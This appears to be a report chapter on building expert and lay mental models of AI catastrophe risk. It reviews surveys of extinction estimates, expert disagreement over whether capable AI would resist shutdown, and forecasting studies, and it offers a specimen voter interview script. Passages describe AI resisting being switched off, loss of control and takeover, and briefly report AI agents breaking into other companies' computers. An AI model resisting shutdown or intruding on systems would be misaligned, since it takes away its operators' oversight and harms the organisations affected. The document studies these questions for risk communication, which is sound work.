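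AI experts disagree about mechanism, probability, timing and who counts as an expert. Of the first three, only disagreement about mechanism changes the arrows in the diagram, because an arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is. Suppose one specialist thinks an unsafe system would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time, another thinks 3%, and both think a safe system never would. They would draw the same arrow. A specialist would leave it out only if they thought the chance was the same whether or not the system was safe, which would be a disagreement about mechanism. Who counts as an expert has to be settled first, because the people on the panel decide which arrows go in.

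### Estimates of the odds

The latest large survey of researchers' extinction estimates dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its results from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The lower half of the answers can't average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

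In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also says that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. The result is therefore hard to attribute to campaigners, although an estimate from someone who has barely considered the question is little more than a guess. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because AI has improved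 so much since 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. A further 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% the disempowerment of humans. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common than any of these.

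Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. This fairly describes their main worries, but we can infer little from it about their estimates. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and mass unemployment at 60% might well name jobs as the main worry, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. The categories are also hard to match with routes to catastrophe. "Malicious use" could mean a faked video or an engineered virus, and few respondents who worried about misuse specified what they meant. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, but the 4% response rate it reports is still a good reason for caution.

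Well-known individuals differ even more sharply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for permanent disempowerment, and they depend on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was an even chance of a slowdown that removed the danger entirely, his overall estimate would be 35%, lower than Irving's.

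### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, February 2025) comes closest to measuring disagreement about mechanism. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. The respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Each of these beliefs adds or removes an arrow in the diagram. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always switch AI off, and 51% expected such drives to emerge.

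Field also asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One person named the idea that AIs can be turned off, and another named the idea that AI will end up destroying humans. A third thought people were looking for a rogue AI when the real danger was slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. Each of the three would correct something that another would put in the diagram.

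Many of the experts surveyed didn't know the safety literature. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea, central to Carlsmith's argument, that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival. Experts who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23). The contrast was clearer for scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought AI could always be switched off, compared with 41% of the rest.

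Field suggests that some sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so worry could also lead to familiarity. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and a small group that is both well read and worried could by itself produce some of the correlation between familiarity and worry.

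Field's own experiment gives the suggestion little support. Participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and none of the passages changed their views much, though one short passage is a weak test of the effect of a year's reading. The most worried participants were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally well attribute their worry to ignorance of engineering.

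### Whether argument brings experts together

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, conducted with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

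On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. They rated dangerous capabilities highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the concentration of power at 18.0%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These numbers are higher than the median of 5% for extinction, but they measure something much milder. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, around a thousandth of the world's annual output, counted as a catastrophe. The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, because its members worked on AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and they rated only the risks they specialised in.

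By the last round, the experts largely agreed that AI users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, are the most responsible for acting. They agreed most at the ends of the scale. For example, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met the study's test for consensus, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings.

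Experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", a level that includes up to 99 deaths, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI pursuing goals of its own, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. Reading other people's reasons changed some experts' minds. One revised the scores for competition between developers after deciding that several severe scenarios began with companies cutting corners on safety.

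Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, might resolve disagreements that a Delphi study can't. Earlier attempts have been discouraging. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%.

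Josh Rosenberg and colleagues later brought together 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, to look for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change their minds. The worried group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap. But for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, their median estimates were 40% and 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI would do terrible harm was about how soon the harm would happen and how severe it would be.

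### Forecasts of when

The dates experts give depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Even for tasks, people who named the year when the chance would reach 50% chose one 17 years away, while people who gave the chances for set years implied a date 34 years away. Two specialists who seem to disagree by decades may have answered different questions.

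Some of the disagreement about dates is real. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems. AI solved one in 2026. In the survey, a quarter of the experts had given it an 81% chance of doing so by 2040, and another quarter had given it only 30%.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace with the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Lifland,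 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. By those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

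The 1.9 figure is uncertain. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR got values between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions, which would make AI's contribution between 1.08 and 2.5 times. The public version of METR's report also leaves out some of the key evidence. Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast against several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend only on METR. Other specialists interpret the same news very differently. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that there are many sceptics.

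Disagreement about timing doesn't change the voter's diagram, but it can change r, the share of the danger that a law removes. Suppose a pause would halve the danger in each year it was in force, but could not start before January 2029. One specialist spreads a 10% risk evenly over the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. The pause covers 18 of those years, so r is 45%. Another spreads the same 10% evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030. The pause covers two of them, so r is 25%. If all the danger came before 2029, r would be zero, even though the arrow from the law to AI's capability would still be correct.

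### Who gets to be an expert

Each of these studies defined an expert differently. Grace and colleagues counted people who had published AI research at a leading venue. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The average ratings in Field's survey show that the choice of definition greatly affects the results on what would cause a catastrophe.

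| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so that group's averages are rough. Still, a panel of safety researchers would almost certainly draw an arrow from AI's capability to its resistance to shutdown, while a panel of academics would disagree about whether it belongs. The choice of panel would therefore determine whether a lay person's confidence that people could shut an AI down counts as a misconception.

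Neither panel is neutral, because many people go into AI safety because they are already worried, and people who build AI for a living have reasons to think it safe. Self-selection can greatly affect the estimates. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

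A team could try choosing experts by their forecasting record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a mostly junior group of AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

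These results are a good reason to include worried specialists on the panel, and they weaken the case for trusting superforecasters' very low estimates. They don't show that those specialists are right about catastrophe. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and someone who accurately predicts a system's test scores can still be wrong about whether anyone could switch it off.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports estimates from 241 language models, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates are much closer together than those of human experts, but they don't resolve the experts' disagreement. The models learned from much of the same text, so their estimates are far from independent.

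### When experts agree on a number

Most experts in the surveys grant some chance of catastrophe, so some people think the disagreement is shallow. A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers who answered gave 5% or more, and 77% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This much agreement might seem to be enough for a voter considering a law that is worth passing whenever p is above 1%.

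But that threshold holds only if the law removes a tenth of the danger, and how much it removes depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Suppose two experts both put the odds of catastrophe at 5%. The first is worried that someone will make a virus with the help of existing AI systems, and the second that future systems will escape human control. A pause on developing more capable AI does nothing about the first danger. If it removes a quarter of the second, a voter who believes the second expert would expect the pause to lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points, while a voter who believes the first would expect no reduction.

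The comments in the Delphi study show that experts imagined different scenarios when rating the same risk. One of the 24 risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. One expert imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments to solve a human problem and creates a virus that escapes. Another expected misaligned systems to go undetected and then carry out long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A third doubted that a single superintelligence would appear by 2030 and expected smaller kinds of damage from many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or users' attention. Others denied that AI has goals at all. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level of harm, and an average of their points doesn't show which pathways they pictured.

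Experts can also share a diagram but disagree about the probability, like Carlsmith and the hypothetical specialist who put Carlsmith's third premise at 4%. So a team can't learn from a survey of probabilities, however large, how many different diagrams its experts would draw. Experts weren't asked to draw a diagram in any of these studies. The closest available evidence is still the ratings that 111 people gave to nine statements.

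## What to do when experts share no single model

Since the early 2000s, some researchers have used the mental-models approach on other technologies so new that specialists did not yet understand the risks. Like researchers studying AI, they needed an expert model before the science was ready. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, advise practitioners on adapting the method to public decisions about such technologies. Both had worked on a project about burying carbon dioxide, where the main difficulty was that the public knew nothing about it. Nanoparticles posed the further problem that experts didn't know enough about them.

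### Nanoparticles

Nanoparticles are roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. Manufacturers add engineered ones to products such as cosmetics and food packaging. When Kara Morgan wrote *Development of a Preliminary Framework for Informing the Risk Analysis* (2005), few studies had tested whether they harm people. Specialists knew more about ultrafine dust and the debris from medical devices, but Morgan warned that engineered particles might behave so differently that reasoning from those cases would add uncertainty.

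She interviewed nanotechnology researchers and turned their judgements into a set of influence diagrams, partly to help decide which properties of the particles to study first. For nanoparticles in food, part of such a diagram might be

particle size → passage through the gut wall → particles in the organs ← persistence in the body

Kara Morgan thought the necessary research could take decades, so she designed her framework so that it could be updated as results arrived. Until then, its arrows were hypotheses. Many of the arrows in a diagram of AI catastrophe would also be hypotheses.

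Flari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2011) point out in *Expert judgment based multi-criteria decision model to address uncertainties in risk assessment* that no data supported these links, so the diagrams could not predict how dangerous a particle was. This is a serious limitation for a regulator deciding whether to approve a product, but it matters less to a team planning interviews, because an arrow shows what to ask about even if nobody knows how strong the effect is.

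Flari and colleagues inferred experts' beliefs from how they ranked products. They described 26 invented food products by ten criteria, such as particle size, solubility and persistence in the body. Of the 53 specialists they invited, 21 completed the exercise, each ranking the five products that worried them least and the five that worried them most. The researchers then calculated the weight on each criterion that best explained the rankings. They tested these weights by predicting rankings they had held back and rankings from a partly different group of experts. The predictions were imperfect but reasonably good.

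AI specialists could rank hypothetical AI systems in the same way. The systems might differ in how capable they are, whether they have internet access and whether their operators can cut the power. If a specialist ranks every system as safe when its operators can cut the power, however capable it is, she probably doesn't believe that greater capability leads systems to resist shutdown. Researchers could learn this without asking her to draw anything.

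But it would reveal only what specialists think. Flari and colleagues' model predicted experts' rankings, but all 21 experts could have been wrong about the food. The researchers also chose the criteria themselves. They left out the particles' chemical nature because they reasoned that nobody would knowingly put acutely toxic material in food, so an expert worried about chemistry had no way to express that concern.

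### Carbon capture and storage

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) takes carbon dioxide from a power plant before it reaches the air and puts it deep underground. Claire Palmgren and colleagues studied public views of it in 2004. Most people had never heard of CCS, so an interviewer who opened with "Tell me about CCS" would have learned very little. The researchers therefore gave people a short written explanation before interviewing them.

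Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2019), in *Reflections on an Interdisciplinary Collaboration To Inform Public Understanding of Climate Change*, recall that people paid more attention to the risks than to the benefits, and that the idea of burying carbon dioxide reminded them of nuclear waste. It's hard to know how much the explanation they had just read shaped these reactions. Interviewers can avoid this problem when they ask about AI in general, because nearly everyone has heard of it, but they might have to explain a particular law.

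Many people also wanted to compare CCS with wind and solar power. The researchers had planned to write only about CCS but widened the project to ten technologies, including energy efficiency. Interviews changed the descriptions too. People asked how long each kind of plant lasts, which the experts had factored into their cost figures but not mentioned.

For *Informed public preferences for electricity portfolios with CCS and other low-carbon technologies* (Fleishman, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan, 2010), 60 people from community groups in Pittsburgh ranked the ten technologies and seven combinations of them after reading balanced material on the costs and benefits of each. *Public Preferences of Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low-Carbon Technologies*, a draft of the study that covers 54 participants, reports that they liked energy efficiency best, followed by nuclear power, an advanced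 kind of coal plant with CCS, and wind. Yet they rated CCS by itself only slightly favourably.

In Palmgren's study, combinations that included coal with CCS had come last. The two studies differed in too many ways to show exactly why. Palmgren's participants had learned something about the risks of CCS but nothing comparable about the other technologies, and had seen no cost comparison.

A voter considering a pause on AI development is in a similar position if a leaflet describes only the pause. She also needs to know what compulsory safety tests, better emergency planning or no new law would do. The comparison may make some expert disagreements irrelevant to her choice. If two specialists disagree about the odds of catastrophe but both think safety tests would remove more of the danger than a pause, and at lower cost, she can choose between the two laws without knowing whose odds are right.

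The choice of options can also settle a dispute in advance. In all seven combinations, Fleishman and colleagues kept wind below 7% of Pennsylvania's expected generating capacity in 2030 and solar panels below 1%, because they considered larger shares unrealistic. Participants who disagreed could not vote for a combination with more wind or solar. A team would be making a similar choice for its readers if it left an international treaty out of its AI materials because its own experts thought China would never sign.

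Bruine de Bruin wanted simpler wording and Morgan wanted to keep technical details, so their colleague Lauren Fleishman asked members of the public to read the drafts aloud and say what confused them. Readers can settle a disagreement about how to explain something, but not one about whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

### How lay people picture scientific uncertainty

A message about a disputed risk has to explain the dispute, and readers already have a mental model of scientific uncertainty. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) reports interviews with 31 people in New Zealand about where uncertainty in the science of natural hazards comes from. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped the notes and drew links between groups they thought were related.

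| Group | People | Notes per person | Clusters per person | Links per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 11 | 18.8 | 5.45 | 6.9 |
| People with some scientific training or work | 10 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Lay people | 10 | 22.3 | 4 | 2.2 |

Lay people wrote slightly more notes than scientists, though scientists' notes often combined several ideas. Lay people drew about a third as many links as scientists, and some said that everything was related. The groups were small, and some lay people produced complex maps, so the averages are only a rough guide.

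The contents of the maps matter more for a leaflet on AI. Scientists talked about the limits of their models, which lay people didn't mention. Only lay people treated trust as a separate topic, which included scientists' reputations and political influence. Someone who thinks this way may read "experts disagree about AI" and conclude that some of the experts can't be trusted. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists personal interests, incompetence, differences in method and the complexity of the world as possible causes of scientific disputes. A leaflet should therefore explain why experts disagree. For AI catastrophe, one reason is that the most dangerous systems don't exist yet, so nobody can test them.

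### Missing data and missing agreement

Nanoparticle specialists lacked data, but they could largely agree on what data they needed. Most toxicologists, for example, would accept a well-run experiment showing whether a particle of a given size passes through the gut wall. But *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) found that experts' views on precaution, novelty and regulation helped predict how risky they thought nanomaterials were, and better data on particles might not have changed those views.

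AI specialists agree much less about what would settle the matter. Worried and sceptical forecasters searched together for questions that might change their minds, but they expected even one of the best to close little of the gap between them. Shutdown tests, for example, may not resolve the dispute, because a sceptic can blame a system's resistance on an artificial test, while a worried specialist can respond to compliance by arguing that a more capable system would comply until it was strong enough not to.

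So Kara Morgan's plan of filling in the diagram as results arrive would work for only some of the arrows, and interviewing more experts won't necessarily help with the others. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes that researchers can build causal models from experts' judgements, but that experts cannot supply knowledge that does not yet exist, however long they discuss the question.

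### One broad diagram

The simplest response is to include in the diagram every route to catastrophe that some expert defends. Interviewers are then less likely to hear a serious idea that has no place in it. For example, a remark about people forgetting how to run things without AI would match a factor in this diagram, but not in one based only on Carlsmith's premises.

A broad diagram favours whoever fears the most routes to catastrophe, although it looks neutral because it leaves nobody out. It includes an arrow whenever one group of experts believes in it, even if another group denies it. A lay person who agrees with the second group then conflicts with the diagram, while one who agrees with the first never does. For example, "AI would fight back if you tried to switch it off" counts as correct and "people could always switch it off" counts as a misconception, simply because the team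 included everything.

A combined diagram may also represent nobody's view. The New Zealand researchers combined each group's maps into a "master" map and explained that it was a tool for comparing groups, not a picture of any participant's thinking. A combined diagram of AI catastrophe would need the same warning. It would be useful as a checklist for choosing topics and coding what people mention, but a poor standard for judging whether their beliefs are correct.

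### Only what nearly everyone accepts

A team could instead keep only the arrows that nearly all its experts accept. A belief that conflicts with the resulting diagram is very probably an error. The studies of electric and magnetic fields are a precedent, since researchers could correct the lay belief about distance while scientists still argued about cancer.

Some facts about AI would qualify. Few specialists would deny that AI agents can break into other companies' computers, since OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. Most would also accept that an American law does not bind a developer in another country. But the off switch wouldn't qualify, and perhaps no complete route to human extinction would either. The resulting diagram could be sound on cyberattacks and fraud but leave out the catastrophe. A reader might conclude from this that experts see no such danger.

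The team would also have to decide what "nearly all" means. If it requires 11 of 12 panel members to accept an arrow, it will sometimes drop arrows that have very wide support. Suppose 90% of all specialists accept an arrow and the team picks its 12 at random. The chance that at least 11 accept it is 0.9¹² + 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹, or about 66%, so the team would drop the arrow about a third of the time.

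### Rival diagrams and the off switch

The team could also draw a separate diagram for each main view and code the same interviews against each. One diagram, for specialists who expect AI to behave like an agent with its own goals, would include

capability of AI → resistance to shutdown → loss of control → AI catastrophe

Another, for specialists who see AI as a tool, would include

capability of AI → harm from a faulty system ← shutdown by operators

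In the tool diagram, a more capable system can do more harm before someone stops it, but no arrow runs from capability to the operators' ability to shut it down.

Suppose an interviewee says, "If it went wrong, people could always switch it off." Two researchers, working separately, first assign the remark to the shutdown factor, which both diagrams include. They then compare it with the arrows in each diagram. They code it as a misconception under the agent diagram, where a capable enough system can resist shutdown, but as correct under the tool diagram, where nothing stops the operators from switching the system off. If 18 of 30 interviewees say something similar, the share with this misconception is 60% under the agent diagram and zero under the tool diagram.

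The table adds three more invented remarks. It assumes that both full diagrams also include misuse.

| Remark | Agent diagram | Tool diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "People could always switch it off." | Misconception | Correct |
| "A clever enough AI would stop you switching it off." | Correct | Misconception |
| "Somebody could use it to attack a power station." | Correct | Correct |
| "It can't hurt anyone unless it has a robot body." | Misconception | Misconception |

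The team can call the belief about robot bodies an error without deciding who is right about shutdown, but it would have to decide that before calling either of the first two remarks an error. If neither speaker knows that specialists disagree about shutdown, they share a gap in knowledge. A voter who opposes a law because she is certain the off switch will work could change her mind on learning that many specialists doubt it.

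A third diagram could produce a third code. Specialists who fear a gradual loss of human influence might consider the remark true but incomplete, agreeing that people could physically switch the systems off but adding that hospitals and food supplies would then fail. "Always" is also correct only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Before splitting the diagram, the team should ask its experts which part of the belief they dispute. They may agree about whether somebody would notice in time and disagree only about whether the switch would work.

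Experts also leave out arrows for different reasons. The New Zealand researchers did not assume that participants who left out a link were denying it, because they had often just been talking about something else. A specialist who draws no arrow to resistance may think resistance is impossible or may not have considered it. The omission justifies a rival diagram only if the specialist thinks resistance is impossible.

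Using more than one diagram takes more work. With 30 interviews and two coders, each diagram requires 60 rounds of coding. Readers who see two diagrams side by side may also assume that experts are evenly divided. The team can report how many panel members support each diagram, but that number depends on whom it invited.

Readers may handle rival accounts better than a cautious communicator expects. The evidence comes from research on gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because more than the usual half of an animal's offspring inherit them. Schairer, Triplett and colleagues (2020), in *Interdisciplinary development of a standardized introduction to gene drives for lay audiences*, developed one introduction for everyone, which makes people's reactions easier to compare. *Moving beyond narrow definitions of gene drive* describes teachers in the United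 States and Britain discussing several accounts, some written to support the technology and some to criticise it. The teachers questioned the accounts, used them to answer one another and sometimes read them in ways their writers hadn't intended. But teachers are used to weighing arguments, and this wasn't a mental-models study, so it is weak evidence of how a hurried voter would cope.

### The disagreement as an uncertain node

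The last option is to draw the reader's decision and include the disputed point as a factor whose value nobody knows yet. For a voter considering a law to pause AI development, the node might be "people can always switch off a dangerous AI", which is either true or false. The diagram needs to show how the answer affects the value of the law, but not which answer is right.

Say the law's benefit would be 0.2 times its cost if the statement is true, because the law would then prevent only a few other harms, and 5 times its cost if the statement is false. If q is the probability that the statement is true, the expected benefit, in units of the cost, is

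0.2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4.8q

This is more than 1 when q is below about 83%. With these invented figures, specialists who put q at 10% and 70% should both support the law, even though they disagree sharply about AI, while one who puts it at 95% should oppose it. The voter only has to decide whether she is more than about 83% sure that shutdown would always work, not which specialist is right about shutdown in general.

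This makes the uncertain node the best option for a message about a decision. It is less helpful for coding interviews, because neither answer to the disputed question counts as an error. It also works for only a few disputes at a time, since five yes-or-no nodes have 32 possible combinations. Some experts would reject the question itself. For example, a specialist who thinks gradual dependence is the real danger may not care whether the switch works.

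*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which news stories that mentioned disagreement among experts made people see climate science as more uncertain. Readers are right to see more uncertainty when experts are divided, but not when they largely agree, as they do about the main cause of global warming. With AI, readers may extend the uncertainty to points that hardly anyone disputes, so the leaflet should say exactly which arrow the experts disagree about.

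### Combining the diagrams

A team can use different diagrams for different tasks. It can start with the broad diagram as a checklist of topics, then code interviews against two or three rival diagrams. It should call a belief an error only if it conflicts with all of the rivals. For the leaflet, the team can diagram the voter's decision and show as uncertain only the disputes that could change her choice.

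If that is too expensive, the team could use one group's model, as the FrameWorks Institute did in its work on AI, and name the group wherever it calls a belief a misconception. In either case, it should keep each interviewee's exact words alongside the codes. If new evidence persuades most specialists that AI systems can resist shutdown, the team can recode the interviews without repeating them. Until then, it can report that 18 of 30 people thought AI could always be switched off, without calling this a misconception.

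## Interviewing lay people and surveying their beliefs about AI

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, want people to talk at length about a risk while the interviewer introduces as few ideas and terms as possible. For example, a finding that 18 of 30 people think they could always switch AI off would mean little if the interviewer had brought up the off switch. Researchers need a nearly finished expert diagram before they write any questions, because the diagram determines which topics the interview should cover.

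### From open questions to narrow ones

After the open first question, the interviewer uses only neutral prompts such as "Can you tell me more about that?" Narrower questions then cover causes, effects and remedies, followed by any factors in the diagram that haven't come up. These questions come later because hearing them first could shape people's answers to the open one. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* reports a study in which participants were interviewed in Swahili about fish stocks and also built a diagram from ready-made causes. The interview had to come first because people who had already seen the causes would probably have repeated them.

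Prompting makes a large difference to what people mention. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a subject, such as kinds of fruit or scary things. Ten people who listed all they could produced 95% of the most salient ideas (roughly, those that the most people mention), while ten people limited to three answers each produced only 53%. Some of the interviewers asked "What other kinds are there?" or repeated a person's earlier answers and asked for more. Listing fruit is easier than explaining how AI might cause a disaster, so the percentages may not apply to interviews about AI, but an interviewer who moves on after three remarks will probably miss a lot.

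### A specimen script

This script is for interviews with American voters about AI, including a law to pause its development. It should take about an hour.

1. "Tell me about artificial intelligence, or AI."
2. "What were you picturing when you talked about AI?"
3. "How might AI affect people in the years ahead, for better or worse?"
4. "You mentioned [the person's own words]. How would that come about?" Then: "What would happen after that?"
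5. "What's the worst thing AI could lead to, if you think it could lead to anything bad?"
6. "What could anyone do to make that more or less likely?" Then: "Is there anything you could do yourself?"
7. "If an AI system started doing something its makers didn't want, what do you think would happen?"
8. "What does the phrase 'AI catastrophe' mean to you, if anything?"
9. "Some people think AI could cause human extinction, and others think it couldn't. What do you think?" Then: "How would it happen?" or "What would prevent it?"
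10. "One proposal is a law that would pause the development of more advanced AI. What do you think would happen if it passed?"

The opening question leaves out the word "risk", because saying "Tell me about the risks of AI" would inform people that AI has risks. Interviewers for *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a study of how lay people interpret climate terms, began with questions such as which three impacts of climate change people worried about most. A similar question about AI might lead someone with no worries to name three.

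The interviewer lets people talk for a while before asking what they were picturing, and doesn't offer a definition. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice*, a New Zealand study, also withheld definitions to avoid influencing people. It reserved one question, about what might increase or decrease uncertainty, for anyone who got stuck. An interviewer on AI could similarly ask what might make things go better or worse.

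The phrase "for better or worse" lets people talk about medicine or homework as readily as about danger. The question about the worst outcome is the first to suggest serious harm, and it doesn't indicate how serious. One person may say "everyone loses their job", which shows how far their fears go. Someone who says "it wipes us out" has raised extinction unprompted, and the interviewer can use the same words in follow-up questions.

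The question about an AI system's makers lets people bring up the off switch themselves. Asking "Could they switch it off?" would invite a yes or no from people who had never considered it.

The interviewer shouldn't say "catastrophe" or "extinction" before the person has finished talking about causes, effects and remedies, unless the person says it first. The interviewer should then ask about catastrophe before extinction, because "catastrophe" is vaguer and some people may take it to mean a stock-market crash. If they had just heard about extinction, they would probably take "catastrophe" to mean extinction. The advertisement for participants must avoid both words too, or it will attract people who already worry about such outcomes. The researchers can advertise a study of what people think of AI, and warn in the consent form that some questions may be upsetting.

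The question about the law comes last because it contains the most information. But people have just been talking about extinction, which may make a pause more attractive to them. The team can therefore use the interviews to learn how people think a pause would work, but it should measure support for a pause in the survey, where it can randomize the order of the questions.

### Keeping the interviewer from teaching

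Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have found that specialists have the most trouble interviewing people without teaching them, perhaps because they are passionate about their subject. An AI safety researcher who hears "they'd just unplug it" will want to object. If she does, she can no longer tell which of the interviewee's later remarks came from her objection. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend interviewing like social workers and anthropologists, who stay encouraging even when a remark sounds wrong and wait through a silence instead of supplying the missing word.

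A single word can give someone a new belief. *A “mental models” approach to the communication of subsurface hydrology and hazards* (Gibson, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) describes how a geoscientist explaining carbon storage spoke of a "bubble" of carbon dioxide. A participant then imagined one large bubble underground that could burst at any time, an idea that greatly distressed some people. AI researchers use many words like this. If an interviewer says that an AI system "escaped", someone may imagine a robot walking out of a laboratory, when the interviewer means that a program reached computers it was not supposed to use.

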